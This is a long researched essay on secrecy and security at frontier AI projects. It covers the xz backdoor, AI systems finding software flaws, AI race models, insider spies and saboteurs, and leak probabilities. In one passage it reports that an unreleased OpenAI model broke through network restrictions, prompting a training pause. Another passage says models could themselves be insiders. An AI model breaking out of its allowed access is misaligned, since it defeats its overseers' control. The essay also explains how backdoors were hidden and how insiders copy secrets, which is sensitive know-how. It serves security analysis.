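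Heartbleed is the standard example of a flaw that went unnoticed in public code. OpenSSL is an open-source library that much of the web uses to encrypt connections. In 2012 its developers released a version with a "heartbeat" feature, which lets one computer send another a short message and ask for it back. The sender also states the message's length, and OpenSSL didn't check that the stated length was correct. An attacker could send a single byte, state a length of 64 kilobytes and receive whatever else was in that part of the server's memory, which might include passwords or the server's private key. Hundreds of thousands of websites ran the faulty code. Anyone could read it, but two years passed before a Google researcher and a Finnish security company independently reported the fault.

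At the time of Heartbleed, OpenSSL had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations. The following year Jim Zemlin, head of the Linux Foundation, explained a run of damaging flaws in open-source code by saying that "the eyeballs weren't really looking", according to Internet News' *Linus' Law is Alive and Well for Software Security* (2015). Closed code did not obviously do better. A few months after Heartbleed, Microsoft had to fix a flaw in its own closed encryption library that could have let attackers run programs on Windows servers.

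In the xz case, someone used the project's openness to gain access to it. XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that most versions of Linux include, and for years one volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it mostly alone. In 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful patches. Other accounts, which may have belonged to the same people, complained that Collin was too slow and pressed him to share the work. Collin wrote that he had long-term mental health problems and that the project was an unpaid hobby. He gradually gave Jia Tan more authority, including the right to publish new versions.

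In February 2024 Jia Tan published a version of xz with a back door. On some Linux systems, it would have let anyone with a secret key run commands through the program that administrators use to log in remotely. Jia Tan had hidden most of the malicious code in files that looked like test data. The instruction that activated it was in the downloadable package but not in the public repository, so a volunteer who read every change there would not have seen how the attack worked. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to xz and published a warning on 29 March, before the back door had reached most stable versions of Linux.

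Freund could investigate because the software was open, but he started because of a slow login, not because he was reviewing xz. Jia Tan spent more than two years becoming an insider, which an attacker could also do by taking a job at a closed company. The main difference is that a company can check who it is hiring. Anyone could read xz's code, but only one or two people had a duty to check new versions, and one of them was the attacker.

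### When AI systems do the looking

A shortage of skilled people willing to read dull code explains much of this history, and AI systems have eased that shortage. In August 2025 DARPA, the American military's research agency, held the final of a contest for systems that find and repair flaws without human help. The finalists' systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source programs and 18 that were already there, at an average cost of about $152 per task. In January 2026 OpenSSL fixed twelve vulnerabilities, all found by an AI system built by the start-up AISLE. Some had been in the code since the 1990s and had gone unnoticed despite the scrutiny that followed Heartbleed.

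AI systems can also search compiled programs for flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic said that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found security holes in closed-source browsers and operating systems. The model reconstructed plausible source code from the compiled program, looked for flaws in the reconstruction, and checked them against the original. Results were more modest in a test early that year by the software company Quesma. The best model found about half of the back doors that experts had hidden in compiled programs, and models often raised false alarms about clean ones.

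False alarms are less of a problem in finding software flaws than in some other fields. Cryptography Engineering reports that models produce many cryptographic results that look right but aren't, but notes that a complete attack is easy to verify because anyone can run it. The same is true of a software flaw that crashes a program or lets an attacker in.

In Anderson's terms, these tools lower λ. If a machine can turn a compiled program back into something like its source in an afternoon, a vendor gains little by withholding the source. Complexity also offers less protection. Large programs used to be safe partly because few people would spend months understanding them, but a model can read even the tedious parts. Security experts had told Swire that knowledge of new attacks often spread slowly because many attackers followed a script and were lost if one step failed, but an attacker with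 a capable model can ask it what went wrong.

Defenders have the same tools and can use them on the original source code before anyone else sees the program. *How Does the Offense Defense Balance Scale* (2019) argues that when both sides invest more, attackers may gain at first by exploiting gaps in the defence, but defenders may gain later, once they have covered nearly everything. Whether software can reach that second stage depends on whether its holes run out, which is the question Rescorla raised. Defenders also have to install their repairs promptly, because an attacker's model can compare the old version of a program with the repaired one and work out what the hole was. Organisations that take weeks to update therefore now run a greater risk.

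Keeping code closed still provides most of its protection when outsiders can't get even the compiled program, as with a project's internal tools. A model can probe such a tool only from outside, where the project can watch and limit its attempts. The protection ends if somebody steals the source, because the thief can then have a model search it for flaws at leisure. Access to one employee's account may be enough to steal it if a company keeps most of its code in one shared place, as OpenAI reportedly did.

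A project can prepare for this by adding barriers instead of hiding the ones it has. If three independent barriers each stop nine in ten attempts, one attempt in a thousand succeeds. A fourth barrier of the same quality would then offset a tenfold increase in attempts, provided the four don't share a flaw.

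## The case for concealing a frontier AI project, and whether it can be done

Some people who expect AI to become extremely dangerous want a frontier project to keep its research secret. They worry that anyone who obtained the research could build the same system with less care. Some also argue that rivals who learn how far the project has got will cut corners to catch up.

### Closure, operational security and locked-down laboratories

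Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for more than twenty years, wrote *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* in 2017, though it wasn't published until 2022. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do nearly any mental work at least as well as people. The paper lists six things a responsible AGI project would need, including research closure and strong operational security.

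Closure is a project's ability to keep code, designs and ideas within a trusted group, so that by default staff don't publish. At the weakest level, people accept that some colleagues want to keep secrets, and a researcher can decline to publish with moderate personal drawbacks. At the next level, a group that understands the reasons for secrecy works in a closed silo with the leadership's approval. Yudkowsky called closure adequate only if everyone on the project agrees with it and nobody receives information they don't need.

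Operational security protects the project from theft. The weakest level keeps strangers from wandering through the building, and the next stops an amateur from stealing the code. At the adequate level, a major government couldn't steal the code unnoticed without an unusual effort. Staff would be screened as if for a government security clearance, and the code would run in a guarded room with no outside network connection. This is close to RAND's level 4. Yudkowsky rated military-grade security higher still, but feared that seeking it would put the project under commanders he didn't trust.

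He asked for this much because he expected that, for at least a year, the developer would have a system that could cause a catastrophe if someone removed its safeguards, but couldn't yet rely on it to stop others from building one. He guessed that a careless team with the leaked ideas could build an unsafe version with a tenth of the labour. Someone who expects a shorter dangerous period, or a less destructive system, has less reason to accept the drawbacks.

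Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more geopolitical case in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wanted American companies to keep both weights and methods from China. He argued that protecting the methods was more urgent because stealing GPT-4's weights would not have helped China much, while researchers were already working out the methods for much stronger systems. He thought those methods could help as much as having ten to a hundred times the computing power, while American export controls perhaps tripled what Chinese developers paid for computing power.

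His remedies included background checks, isolated data centres, secure offices, and approval from several people before anyone could run code. He estimated that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, but that only dozens at each company needed the details of any one breakthrough. If these measures slowed research by 10%, he wrote, America would do better to keep 90% of its progress than to have all of it stolen. That comparison overstates his case, because thieves need time to use what they steal, so a poorly secured project would keep some of its lead, and even strict security would not prevent every theft.

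Neither proposal asks a project to hide that it exists. Both are mostly about methods and access.

### Can knowing about rivals make a race more dangerous?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a mathematical version of the argument for hiding progress. It models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and then chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

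A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, the team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up must lower its own safety to s − Δ to overtake. Winning is then worth s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). These are equal when s = Δ/e, so the leader must cut its safety to that level before the runner-up gives up. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader wins with a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster.

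If each team knows only its own capability, a strong team can assume that it is probably well ahead and take more care. The serious risk then comes from a weak winner, which requires all the teams to be weak. For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Bitter rivals (e = 1, μ = 2) | Milder rivals (e = 0.5, μ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 0% |
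| Only its own capability | 33% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 42% |

Total ignorance is the safest case, but a project can't produce it by concealment, because it knows roughly how good its own systems are. Concealment can only move the race from the bottom row to the middle one. That lowers the risk by about nine percentage points when rivals are bitter, but raises it when they are milder. Armstrong and colleagues also noted that secrecy can hinder the trust teams would need to reach an agreement.

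The result depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped it. In their model a state with net performance kᵢ beats a rival with kⱼ with this probability:

e^(mkᵢ) / (e^(mkᵢ) + e^(mkⱼ))

Here e is the mathematical constant, and m measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of winning if m is 1 and a 99% chance if m is 10. In their model, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge unless m is high, because states that discover they are far apart compete less. They expect m to be high when a technology builds on an existing one, which seems to describe much of recent AI progress. So the model weakens the general case for secrecy but doesn't clearly settle the question for AI.

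Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe questioned a different step, the idea that close races are the dangerous ones. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, they model two states that gain knowledge over time and choose whether to deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. If the states are only moderately hostile, or one is far behind, the laggard waits unless it catches up, so catching up raises the risk. But a capable laggard that badly wants to win will risk deploying early while it is behind, and the danger falls if it catches up. Both states always know each other's capability, so the model doesn't test secrecy directly, but it implies that concealment could increase the risk if it keeps a bitter rival slightly behind.

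All three models treat the race as a contest for one prize and assume that teams adjust their effort to what they know. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, doubts the second assumption. In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, from April 2025, he wrote that he had once feared announcements would make rivals race harder, but now expected them to race about as hard as they could whatever they heard. If he is right, hiding progress does little to reduce their effort, and the case for concealment rests on keeping them from getting methods and weights.

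### Hiding the project itself

A new frontier project needs many chips, a building to house them and enough electricity for a town. Chip suppliers know who placed the order, the power company knows who asked for a connection, and commercial satellites can photograph the construction. The project also has to recruit from a small group of specialists, whose colleagues will notice if several of them stop publishing and won't name their employer. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recommends that governments monitor chip shipments and keep inventories of advanced chips to stop smuggling. The same records would expose an unannounced buyer.

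A company that already runs large data centres can hide a project much more easily. A data centre looks the same from above whether its chips are running models for customers or training a secret one. The company does not need to place unusual orders or explain a sudden burst of hiring. Outsiders can estimate how much computing power it has, but not what it is using that power for.

Investors get some information that satellites can't provide. Anthropic said in its October 2026 share prospectus that it had delayed training a new model for more than a month to protect its weights better, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the delay was probably real. But nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one.

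Secret projects inside technology companies have often leaked because too many employees knew about them. Kokotajlo expects secrecy to become easier as AI systems take over more of the research and fewer people need to know.

### Hiding what the systems can do

A developer normally has a model for some time before the public does. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its launch, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). In his 2025 essay, Kokotajlo guessed that the public typically heard of a frontier capability three to nine months after it first existed. Companies sometimes announce a capability sooner. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) mentions an OpenAI model that had reached gold-medal level in the leading mathematics competition. The result was public, but OpenAI planned to withhold the model for months.

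The 2026 cases suggest that announcements now come sooner than Kokotajlo guessed, even when releases don't. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, but told the public in April what a preview version could do. So the capability stayed secret for about two months, though the model was out of general use for about four. OpenAI took seven weeks to reveal that it had paused training of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after one of them broke through network restrictions, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026).

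Staff also talk about unreleased models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said that both companies had unreleased models far stronger than their public ones. Sometimes a company reveals a model by using it, as when an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that came from an unreleased version of Claude.

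OpenAI went further in November 2026 and published how well its models predict text, a measure it had used internally for years. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* concedes that the figures help competitors see where the company stands, but argues that the industry urgently needs shared safety measures. Thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that the figures even cover OpenAI's next internal model, which is well ahead of GPT-6.2. OpenAI evidently gave more weight to trust, which Armstrong and colleagues mentioned in passing, than to the danger they had calculated.

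These examples are biased because they can't include capabilities that companies have kept hidden. Hiding may also become more attractive. Of 20 researchers who gave a clear answer in interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research internal, and only a fifth expected a public release. OpenAI has already benefited from using a model internally before releasing it. The head of its coding product described Astra, before its general release, as "probably our biggest competitive advantage", and said it had let his team bring some plans forward by six months (Liberty (2026), in *Living One Model Ahead*).

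Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, adds that releasing a model takes a lot of work, such as building filters against misuse, and a company in a hurry would rather skip that work. Even if the delay before release stays the same in months, the difference in capability between internal and public models grows as progress speeds up.

Companies also have a financial incentive to release their models. A company recoups much of its training spending in the few months after release, before competitors catch up, according to a passage by the policy analyst Dean Ball that Willison (2026) reproduced. Each week a company withholds a model shortens that period. It could still earn revenue by selling a weaker version and keeping the best one to itself, as one of the interviewed researchers expected.

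### Hiding how they work

Outsiders who can't work out a training trick from a model's answers can still train their own model on those answers, which is called distillation. Developers can prevent this by not releasing the model, and the same researcher cited distillation as a reason not to release the strongest versions.

Rivals also find things out for themselves. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasoned at length before answering, and hid most of that reasoning from users. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. In ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, Amodei said he thought R1 contained some important innovations but was about as cheap as the field's usual fall in costs would predict. Releasing a product like o1 reveals part of the secret, because competitors learn that such a model is possible and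 worth the effort.

More systematic figures show a similar gap. According to the research group Epoch AI, the best models with downloadable weights have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026, or by six under a stricter test. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, as Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports.

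In 2024 Aschenbrenner expected American companies to be years ahead if they kept their secrets. They aren't, but it is hard to say why. Rivals may have stolen the methods, hired people who knew them, distilled the models or had the same ideas. They may also have matched the results with different methods, in which case some of the original methods could still be secret. In Yudkowsky's weakest kind of project, somebody always objects that another team will publish the idea in six months anyway. Six months is a reasonable estimate on these figures, but it would leave a project well short of the year he wanted.

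Leaks through departing staff are probably the hardest to prevent. Aschenbrenner worried that a Chinese company could offer someone $100 million to join it and bring everything he remembered. He cited the trading industry as evidence that secrets can still be kept. People there told him that an hour's conversation could wipe out their firm's advantage, yet the firms keep it. The comparison is encouraging but loose, because trading firms often pay leavers to stay out of the industry for months, and by then much of what they know is out of date. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, generally doesn't enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor.

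### Whether hiding attracts attention

Concealment may make a project a more tempting target. Delaney and Acharya point out that an adversary who wants to reach the frontier has to steal a model while it is still internal, because it is months old by the time it is released. The longer a company keeps its best model to itself, the more that theft is worth, because outsiders can't rent the model and can get it only by stealing it.

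The danger is greater between states. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a government that sees a rival bidding for dominance through AI is likely to sabotage the rival's project by hacking the training or, in the extreme, attacking the data centre. They recommend making data centres more transparent to keep this standoff stable. A hidden project discovered by a foreign intelligence service would look much more like a bid for dominance than an announced one.

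This objection has limited force for the best-known developers, such as OpenAI, because every serious intelligence service is presumably watching them already. But concealment could attract a good deal of attention to an unknown company that suddenly bought a hundred thousand chips.

Proponents can also reply that a secret doesn't need to last. Aschenbrenner thought that a lead of one to two years would leave a reasonable margin for safety work, and that one to two months would leave none. Even short delays seem to matter, since Amodei called a six-week postponement of training "very substantial" in a race this close. But a lead makes the world safer only if the developer spends it on safety rather than using its secret model to go faster. One good use of the time, as Delaney and Acharya suggest, is to let security firms find and repair flaws before attackers get a similar model, though this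 requires telling those firms about the model.

A developer's lead also runs out even without theft. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei said in October 2026 that Anthropic had probably lost much of a several-month lead by holding back Mythos.

### How long the secrets last, and against whom

An established developer can probably hide a new project from the public and competitors for several months, and perhaps longer if few people work on it. A newcomer that has to build its own data centre probably can't hide it for long from anyone who looks. A striking capability seems to stay secret for about two months at companies whose staff talk to journalists, though finer details, such as exactly where a model fails, may stay secret until release.

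A broad idea is likely to be safe only until a product reveals it and rivals catch up, which has been taking them four to twelve months. The details that make the idea work well could stay secret longer if only dozens of people know them and most of those people don't leave.

These estimates apply to the public, to criminals and to competitors that don't spy. A capable state can recruit one of those dozens of people or break into their computers, so a project would be unwise to count on hiding anything from it for more than a few weeks. Kokotajlo expects the Chinese government to find out what American companies are doing even if the American public doesn't, much as Soviet spies knew more about the atomic bomb than Congress did. A project has to rely on access controls against such a state, as it does against its own staff.

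## What is known about insiders who steal, leak or sabotage

A frontier AI project can't hide its work from the people who do it, so it needs to know how employees end up stealing, leaking or sabotaging it. Most of the evidence comes from governments, nuclear sites and ordinary companies, and nearly all of it concerns people who got caught.

### Kinds of insider

Careless insiders cause harm without meaning to. John Deutch, a director of the CIA, handled highly classified information on an insecure computer connected to the internet. An engineer today might paste code into a chatbot that their employer hasn't approved. Verizon's *2026 DBIR*, a yearly study of data breaches, reports that source code was the most common kind of material shared this way.

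Thieves take something for their own benefit, often to use in their next job. A recruited agent steals for an outsider who approached him after he joined, while a planted agent was already working for the outsider when he applied. Ana Montes, for example, was already working for Cuban intelligence when she joined the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985, and she spied there for sixteen years.

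Saboteurs damage or alter things. In 1982, Rodney Wilkinson set off explosives on a reactor vessel at South Africa's Koeberg nuclear power station before the plant began operating (Bunn and Sagan, 2014, *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*). Leakers on principle give secrets to the press or the public because they think people should know them. Chelsea Manning, an American soldier, sent WikiLeaks thousands of classified reports in 2010.

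These types overlap. Wilkinson was a saboteur, but he was also an agent and a man of principle, because he was working with the African National Congress, which was fighting apartheid.

### Americans who spied

*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 people and was written for PERSEREC, the US Defense Department's centre for research on personnel security. The centre's researchers worked from press reports, court papers and books, and judged motives from these rather than from interviews. They included some people who fled or died before trial. The table groups the spies by when they began spying.

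| | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Volunteered, rather than being recruited | 51% | 64% | 59% |
| Stopped before passing anything on | 9% | 39% | 28% |
| Spied for five years or more | 37% | 26% | 18% |
| Only or main motive: money | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Only or main motive: divided loyalties | 22% | 18% | 35% |
| Only or main motive: disgruntlement | 17% | 7% | 15% |
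| Only or main motive: coercion | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Received no payment (where known) | 35% | 60% | 68% |

Most of these people were volunteers who went looking for a buyer, and friends or relatives brought in 11 of the 27 recruits who began after 1989. A project that watched only for foreign recruiters would therefore miss most cases of this kind. *Treason 101*, a US government summary of espionage data, reports that disgruntlement and revenge were much more common among volunteers than recruits. It also describes recruitment by coercion as rare.

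"Divided loyalties" means putting another country or cause before the United States. This motive now appears about as often as money, but the numbers are small, so the proportions can change a lot. In the 2008 edition of the same research, 17 of the 37 spies who had begun since 1990 acted mainly from ideology or allegiance and 10 for money, according to The Washington Times (2008). By 2017 the figures were 24 for divided loyalties and 25 for money, out of 67. The proportions also depend on the mix of offences. Prosecutors have increasingly brought cases over leaks, illegal exports and stolen trade secrets, which add different kinds of people to the count.

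The fall in long spying careers, which Herbig calls heartening, is weaker evidence than it looks. Someone who began in 2012 couldn't have spied for five years by 2015, when the data end, and the most successful recent spies may still be at work. Many of those who failed early had offered their secrets to an undercover FBI agent, so they tend to be the clumsier ones. About a third of the latest group lasted between one and five years, ample time to copy a set of model weights.

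Few spies seem to join an organisation in order to betray it. According to *A Guide to the Psychology of Espionage* (2014), employees more often find themselves later in circumstances that make spying look reasonable or even attractive. Half of the latest group in the PERSEREC data were at least 40 when they began spying. Often a problem had built up over months before a further setback, such as another divorce lawyer's bill, pushed the person to act. A third of the 209 people in the data reportedly had trouble with debt beforehand, and a tenth had marital problems. But many people with debts or unhappy marriages never spy, and the study has no comparison group of loyal colleagues. It probably also undercounts planted agents, since a foreign service that prepares someone for years will also teach him to avoid attention.

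A popular scheme, MICE, sorts spies' motives into money, ideology, compromise or coercion, and ego. *The Psychology of Espionage* (Charney, 2014) traces it to the memoir of Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who defected in 1979. The scheme leaves out disgruntlement and suggests that motives are easier to separate than they are. Two-thirds of the latest group had more than one motive.

### Saboteurs and the warnings before them

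CERT, a computer security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has the best-known collection of cases from ordinary employers. Its *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats* (2006) draws mainly on research with the US Secret Service. CERT and the Secret Service's joint study of sabotage covered 49 attacks on employers' computer systems between 1996 and 2002.

Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak (2008, cited in Bunn and Sagan) analysed sabotage cases and found that 92% of the attacks followed a bad event at work, such as a dismissal, a demotion or a dispute. Well over half of the attackers were already seen as disgruntled. Most used their knowledge of the security systems and created ways in that their employers didn't know about. Employers can at least predict when the danger will be highest, because they usually know whom they are about to dismiss. One practice in a later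 edition of the guide is to deactivate computer access after someone leaves (CERT), though that won't help if the person has already created a second account.

The same analysis found that 97% of the saboteurs had worried a supervisor or colleague beforehand. That figure doesn't measure what fraction of employees who worry their colleagues become saboteurs, which is surely tiny. It may also be inflated, because people remember a colleague's odd remarks much better once they know what he did.

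Even so, colleagues do ignore strong warning signs. Nidal Hasan, an American army psychiatrist, defended suicide bombers to colleagues for years before he killed thirteen people at Fort Hood in 2009. Removing him would have meant a lot of work, and he was about to transfer to another base, so his superiors wrote him good reviews. Two offices of an FBI-led task force knew that he was emailing a foreign terrorist, and each thought the other was monitoring the messages. Sharif Mobley worked at five American nuclear plants before the Yemeni authorities arrested him over alleged links to al-Qaeda. While working at the plants, he told fellow union members to "look out" if a holy war came. The rules required them to report him, but apparently nobody did.

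### Nuclear sites and other guarded places

Bunn and Sagan collected their cases to warn nuclear managers, drawing partly on a 2011 workshop with people from casinos, drug companies, intelligence agencies and other organisations that guard something valuable. Because they deliberately chose failures, their cases are good evidence of how defences break down, but they can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

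Insiders committed or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. Leonid Smirnov, who took 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a Russian plant in 1992, was a trusted, longtime employee. In one database of crimes at guarded non-nuclear sites, guards committed 41% of the insider thefts. About a tenth of the crimes in that database involved several insiders working together, but few nuclear security experts in a later survey thought such conspiracies were even somewhat credible.

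Insiders can be forced to conspire. In 2004 a gang robbed the Northern Bank in Belfast, where two managers had to act together to open the vault. The gang took both managers' families hostage and left with £26 million. Prosecutors later accused one of the managers of taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him. Coercion is rare in cases of American spies, but most of them presumably had families living safely in the United States. An AI researcher with parents in an authoritarian country may be in a position more like the bank managers'.

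Insiders also know the defences. Robert Hanssen, who spied for Moscow from inside the FBI's counterintelligence staff, searched the bureau's database for his own name to see whether anyone suspected him. At a Russian nuclear institute that Bunn visited, staff leaving the storage area had to walk through two radiation detectors. Every Thursday the institute switched off the more sensitive one because work in the building next door kept setting it off, so any employee could work out that a theft was less likely to be detected that day.

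### What breach statistics count

The 60% of breaches that security vendors often blame on insiders or "the human element" is a figure that mostly measures something other than employee disloyalty. It comes from the 2025 edition of Verizon's study, and the 2026 edition puts it at 62%. DomainTools (2025), a security company, reproduces the breakdown for 2025: 32% of breaches involved abused passwords or other credentials, 23% involved tricking people, 14% involved errors, and 7% involved somebody's contact with malicious software. The first group includes break-ins by outsiders who log in with a stolen password, which can happen without any employee being disloyal.

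Verizon's figures for insiders are much lower. Of 22,345 breaches in its 2026 report, 12% involved someone inside the organisation, and many of those people had acted by mistake (Verizon). Deliberate misuse of access, which Verizon calls privilege misuse, made up 3% of breaches, down from 7% in 2025 and 8% in 2024 (Verizon).

That fall doesn't mean employees have become more honest. Verizon gathered far more data this year on extortion and espionage campaigns by outsiders, which would shrink the insiders' share even if just as many insiders were stealing. Companies also tend to deal quietly with dishonest employees because they fear embarrassment. And every breach counts equally in the percentages, whether the company lost a mailing list or its most valuable secret. An AI developer therefore can't conclude that insiders account for only 3% of its own risk.

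Changing definitions make insiders harder to count. Until 2023, the British government's personnel security authority used "insider" for someone who exploits their access for unauthorised purposes, or intends to. It then widened the term to anyone who has, or once had, authorised access or knowledge. Martin and Mercer (2025) point out in *I'm Sorry Dave* that this makes everyone an insider. Researchers surveying the same company could count no insiders under the old definition and several thousand under the new one.

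### Edward Snowden

Snowden worked for contractors at an NSA site in Hawaii, for much of that time as a systems administrator. Administrators need wide access to keep computers running, and he could reach a large number of files unrelated to his own work. He copied them in bulk with an inexpensive automated tool and gave them to journalists, who began publishing in June 2013.

Several defences against Snowden failed. He had passed vetting for a high-level clearance. The Hawaii site hadn't yet installed monitoring software that the NSA used elsewhere. A colleague typed a password into Snowden's computer, which let him capture it and gain access to more files. Most importantly, an administrator could copy secrets without anyone else's approval.

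In October 2011, after Manning's leak, President Obama ordered agencies with classified networks to set up insider-threat programmes, but they were slow to do it. After Snowden's leak, the NSA introduced a two-person rule for some of its administrators' work and said it would replace about 90% of its roughly 1,000 administrators with automation. In 2016 the Pentagon began requiring its contractors to run insider-threat programmes too.

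The results were patchy. A Pentagon inspector reported in 2016 that the NSA still hadn't meaningfully cut the number of people with privileged access. The same year the FBI arrested Harold Martin, another NSA contractor, who had been taking secret material home for about twenty years.

A check for greed or foreign loyalty would have passed Snowden because those weren't his motives. He wasn't in debt and had no known foreign handler when he took the files. In 2020 a federal appeals court ruled that the bulk collection of phone records, which he had revealed, was illegal.

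### What vetting and monitoring achieve

Vetting sometimes stops a planted agent, although every spy with a security clearance had passed it. Glenn Shriver took about $70,000 from Chinese intelligence officers while he tried to get a job with the American government, and the FBI arrested him in 2010 before the CIA had hired him. Nobody has a good count of the people vetting has turned away or discouraged from applying.

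Lie detectors have a mixed record. Aldrich Ames passed his tests while selling CIA secrets to Moscow. Jim Nicholson, another CIA officer, did not pass a routine test in October 1995, sixteen months after he started selling secrets to Russia, and the surveillance that followed led to his arrest a year later. The larger problem is that spies are so rare that most people who fail a test will be innocent. In 2003 the US National Research Council gave the example of 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. A test set to catch eight of the ten would also fail about 1,600 innocent people. Any method of screening staff for rare offenders, including software that scores their emails for anger, has the same problem.

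Watching somebody already under suspicion works better. Surveillance made up 36% of the known methods that exposed the latest group of American spies, and tips 22% (Herbig). But the authorities often hide how they caught a spy, and some of that surveillance must have started with a tip. The evidence for monitoring everybody all the time is thin. Martin and Mercer, who want organisations to take personnel security more seriously, concede that many of its established practices have little empirical support. *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats*, a review of 35 years of research, argues against relying on technology alone and reports significant gaps in the research.

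Monitoring can also make staff less loyal. In *Stripped of Agency*, Chase Thiel and colleagues gave about 200 American employees a task on which they could cheat, and told half of them they were under electronic surveillance. That half cheated more. The researchers thought that people who feel watched feel less responsible for their conduct, and found that fair treatment weakened the effect. Cheating on a small task is very different from stealing a company's secrets, but the result fits CERT's finding that most saboteurs had a grievance against their employer.

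Disgruntled staff are also less likely to report a colleague who behaves suspiciously. Bunn and Sagan think employers can reduce disgruntlement cheaply by acting on complaints and dealing with bullying bosses, though they admit nobody knows how much it adds to the risk of the most serious acts. They would also scrap pointless rules, since people who break a silly rule every day get used to breaking rules.

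Some monitoring is much less intrusive than the rest. For example, a company can log every attempt to copy its model weights without reading anyone's private messages. Such a log works just as well against an employee who seems content as against one who seems unhappy.

### What carries over to AI companies

The finding that most malicious insiders decide to act after they join probably applies to AI companies too. If so, background checks at hiring cover only a small part of the risk, and a company needs a way to notice when an employee's circumstances change. It should also take extra care when people leave. Verizon describes insiders who take proprietary data as among the hardest to catch without specific procedures for departing staff.

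Private employers have fewer powers than governments. American law bars most of them from using lie detectors. They have no intelligence files to consult, and they can't tap an employee's phone at home or send undercover agents to offer him money, which is how the FBI caught many of the spies in the PERSEREC data. They can ask the government for help, but they first need a reason to suspect someone.

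AI researchers also have an easier way to profit from secrets. A government employee has to find a foreign buyer and risk a long prison sentence, while a researcher can legally take much of what he knows to a rival. Even a thief may not need to copy a file, and exit procedures do little to stop people from leaving with secrets they remember. Robert Hoffman, a retired US Navy submarine specialist, wrote out secrets from memory for what he thought was Russian intelligence.

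AI companies increasingly give their own models access to code and internal systems. Martin and Mercer argue that such a model can be an insider too, and that security staff should apply their experience with human insiders, for instance by checking whether a model remains trustworthy after deployment. Some of that experience, such as watching for divorce or debt, clearly doesn't transfer to models.

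Beliefs about the work may be the largest difference. Some people at AI companies think the technology could kill everyone, and others think no company should keep it to itself. Either belief could lead a conscientious person to leak or to stage a demonstration. Oleg Savchuk allegedly put a virus into the control computers of the Ignalina nuclear power plant to show that its security needed improving, and hoped for a reward. An AI engineer who thought his company's safeguards were inadequate might persuade himself to do something similar.

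A company would be foolish to treat such beliefs as a warning sign, because they are common among its staff and the people who worry most about safety are often the ones who report problems. It can instead give these employees a credible way to complain, preferably to people outside the management they are complaining about. That may satisfy an employee who thinks the company is ignoring a particular danger, but not one who has decided that the project shouldn't exist. To protect itself from that employee, the company has to limit what any one person can copy or change.

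## How the number of people changes the risk

Anyone with access to a secret might give it away, and each additional person adds to the risk. Telling fewer people therefore helps protect the secret, but how likely each person is to leak matters as much as how many people know. Colleagues can also catch one another, though a very small team can't rely on this.

### The chance of at least one leak

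Suppose that n people can reach an asset, and that each has a probability p of leaking or stealing it in a given year. One person keeps the secret with probability 1 − p. If they all act independently, everybody keeps it with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one leak is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

n should be the number of people with access rather than the total headcount. Nobody has measured p at an AI company, so the rates in this table are only illustrations.

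| People with access | Yearly risk per person | At least one leak in a year | At least one leak in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1% | 5% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 63% | 99% |
| 50 | 2% | 64% | 99% |

The first two rows support the case for a small team. When the total risk is low, it is roughly n times p, so halving the number of people halves the risk. When the risk is higher, halving the number of people reduces it by less than half. For example, going from 1,000 people to 500 lowers the yearly risk from 63% to 39%.

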